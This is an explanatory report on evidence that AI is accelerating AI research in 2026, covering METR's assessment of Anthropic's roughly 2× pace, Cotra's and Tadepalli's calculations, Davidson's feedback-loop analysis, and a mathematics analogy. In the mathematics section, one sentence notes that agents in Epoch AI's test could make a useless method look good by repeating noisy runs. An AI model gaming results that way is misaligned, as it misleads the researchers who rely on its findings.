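Agents do much better when they have a number to improve and can try many small changes. In early 2026, one of Andrej Karpathy's agents tried about 700 changes to his nanochat program in two days. It kept about 20 of them, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. In Prime Intellect's later comparison on the NanoGPT speedrun, Fable 5, working without internet access, closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, but the stronger models chose better experiments, ran them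 more carefully and interpreted noisy results better. The agents in Epoch AI's test lacked these skills, among others, so the next models may do better there too.

### Research speed at Anthropic

An agent that can't invent a method by itself may still help people find one sooner. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is based on 11 weeks that staff from METR, an evaluation group, spent at the company between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the ability of released and unreleased models. They measured ability with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

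| Comparison | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| The same models, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

At 1.9× its earlier pace, Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress in one year. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. But the index covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more benchmarks of such tasks. METR is unsure how far the result applies to less clearly specified work.

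Including unreleased models changes the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public models alone could be read as a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the pace otherwise unchanged, but that this reading fails once internal models are included. The finding surprised some specialists. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026.

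Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, to avoid helping other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable.

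Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2× and called a speedup above 2× plausible. METR calculated 1.97× from one indicator. A separate METR report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. These estimates all come from data that Anthropic supplied, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

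The finding is consistent with Epoch AI's test. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". People still directed the research, and AI helped them do it faster.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling researchers' speed, as Cotra (2026) works out step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

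If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra progress must come from software. At the illustrative rates of 4.1× a year for compute and 3× for software, effective compute grows 12.3× a year. Doubling that pace means growing by 12.3², or about 151×, a year. Compute still contributes 4.1×, so software must contribute 37× instead of 3×. Measured in logarithms, that is 3.3 times its old pace. Cotra gets a software speed-up of 2.5–3×, then uses 2–3× to allow for uncertainty about the size of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it.

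Software progress also depends on experiments. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and only labour increases, then making software progress 2–3× as fast takes 4–9× as much labour (the square of the speedup). Cotra raises this to about 10× because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12×, which is surprisingly close to her estimate, though people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

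Cotra compares a tenfold gain to each researcher getting ten days of work done in one. A simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but it assumes that the speed-up in research compounds as AI improves. A single doubling of pace can't show whether it will.

### AI's share of the speed-up

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI raised Anthropic's pace from about 1.2× to 1.9×. Other factors probably mattered more when progress first sped up in late 2025, but Anthropic redacted the details.

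*Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration**, argues that AI's share should be below 50%. Training compute did not grow faster, but compute for experiments may have. A company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

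If both inputs grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The argument depends on how much research compute Anthropic added. If Tadepalli is right, much of the acceleration would not have happened on a fixed stock of chips.

nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic received the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI would explain the whole speed-up differently. In that case, AI's help with research had little to do with it.

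The 1.4× figure for all developers fits this objection, since a company catching up would speed up more than the field as a whole. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period at Anthropic as one reason its estimate could be too high, but it also suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic had released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation works only if most of the gain came from scaling up the training later that year. The explanation also doesn't account for the evidence METR saw but could not publish.

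The next year of data should help distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic sped up because of a late benefit from reinforcement learning, it should stay at its new pace or slow down as the benefit runs out. If AI is doing the work, progress should speed up further as the models improve, unless something else slows it.

### More code and a limited number of experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

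Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate what the figure means for research as a whole. If the code is as good as before, Kwa's models all imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. For example, if coding and all other research work matter equally and only coding increases, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

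OpenAI shows signs of the same change. A study of its Codex programming tool, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, found that a contributor added code that would have taken very high effort on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier. The Decoder reports that researchers' use of AI, measured in tokens, more than doubled with GPT-5.6, and that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. This was a full training job, but it did not require a new method.

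OpenAI's 2026 report on research acceleration describes code output rising steeply while the number of experiments per researcher levelled off, so growth in code is a poor guide to growth in research. A compute bottleneck would produce this pattern, because agents can write more code on the same chips but can't run more experiments of the same size. Researchers might also have chosen to run fewer, larger experiments, or lacked the time to study more results. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how much compute each experiment used.

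### What the speed-up implies for the feedback loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people tend to run together. AI may automate research sooner than expected, and progress may accelerate once it does. Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for the first and moderate evidence for the second, which depends on a loop with three stages:

- **More capable AI provides more research labour.** Davidson thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to believe, because about two years' worth of progress on the ability index brought a larger increase in labour than he would have expected.
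- **More labour produces more total research effort.** His estimate rises only slightly. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps when compute grows at its old rate. It does not test the milder view, that compute caps research at several times today's pace.
- **More research effort makes AI more capable.** This stage looks a bit stronger, because some of the recent progress seems to have come from improvements being easier to find than before.

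The three effects multiply, so a weak stage can cancel out a strong one. If a shortage of chips stopped extra labour from adding to research effort, the loop would fade however much labour AI provided.

A doubled pace of software progress can rule out few of the ceilings given by the formula for labour and compute. Cotra estimates a 2–3× speedup. With half the weight on compute, that reaches or passes the 2× ceiling at ρ = −1 but is well below the 5.7× ceiling at ρ = −0.4. If Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips, as Tadepalli suspects, the speedup is weaker evidence even against the 2× ceiling.

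In a version published six days earlier, Davidson said the speed-up ruled out strong bottleneck views, but the later version says only that it counts against the most extreme one. METR saw no significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months. This counts slightly against the worry that new methods need ever larger training runs, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

Davidson also uses the loop to answer people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up. If labour did not increase much, the same research effort must have brought more progress than expected, which makes the last stage stronger. This argument would not hold if faster hiring or more compute for experiments explained the speed-up. The explanation from nostalgebraist would also weaken it, because a one-time gain from a new training method is little evidence of how easy the next one will be to find. Overall,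 Davidson thinks the loop "could still go either way".

### The analogy with mathematics

*OpenAI首席科学家提议建立行业统一AI安全标准，预计2027年预训练技术或迎重大突破* (界面新闻, 2026), a Chinese news report, covers a forecast by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, that pretraining could see a major breakthrough in 2027. He thinks fundamental advances could come in an "avalanche", as they recently have in mathematics. He presented the forecast with OpenAI's loss data, which show pretraining already improving much faster in 2026.

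Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind that month for a similar reason. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

AI's record in mathematics makes this a serious argument. In a short time, AI went from producing little original mathematics to solving some of the most famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of its work on that problem, in which a staff member who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and let Claude make the mathematical choices. METR adds that simple prompts can hide the expertise that went into choosing problems, training the model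 and verifying its answers.

Training methods are harder to verify than proofs. A computer can check a formal proof, and nobody needs to repeat the check on a larger scale. A new training method has to be tested in experiments, and one that does well in a small run may fail in a large one. Because the results are noisy, Epoch AI's agents could make a useless method look good by repeating runs, whereas repetition would not get a false proof past a proof checker. Skill at mathematics could still help AI choose better experiments, but it can't replace all experiments.

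A breakthrough in theory can also be worth very little in practice. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and researchers had long suspected that no method could do substantially better. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps, based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. The number of steps falls by a factor of

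n² / n^1.9992 = n^0.0008

For a billion numbers, this is about 1.017, a saving of less than 2%. Halving the work would take a list of about 10^376 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. These figures also assume that each step of the new method takes no longer than a step of the old one. The steps of a complicated method usually take longer, so this one would probably be slower on any list that anyone could store.

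The example shows that counting AI's breakthroughs is a poor way to predict how much compute they will save. It doesn't refute Pachocki's forecast, because researchers judge a pretraining method by how much compute it saves in real training runs. Muon, one of the best recent improvements to pretraining, made learning about 1.5 times as efficient. Even if gains multiplied in full, it would take about six methods that good to give a 10× gain and about 17 to give 1,000×. In the MIT experiments on transformers, the gains from different methods did not multiply in full.
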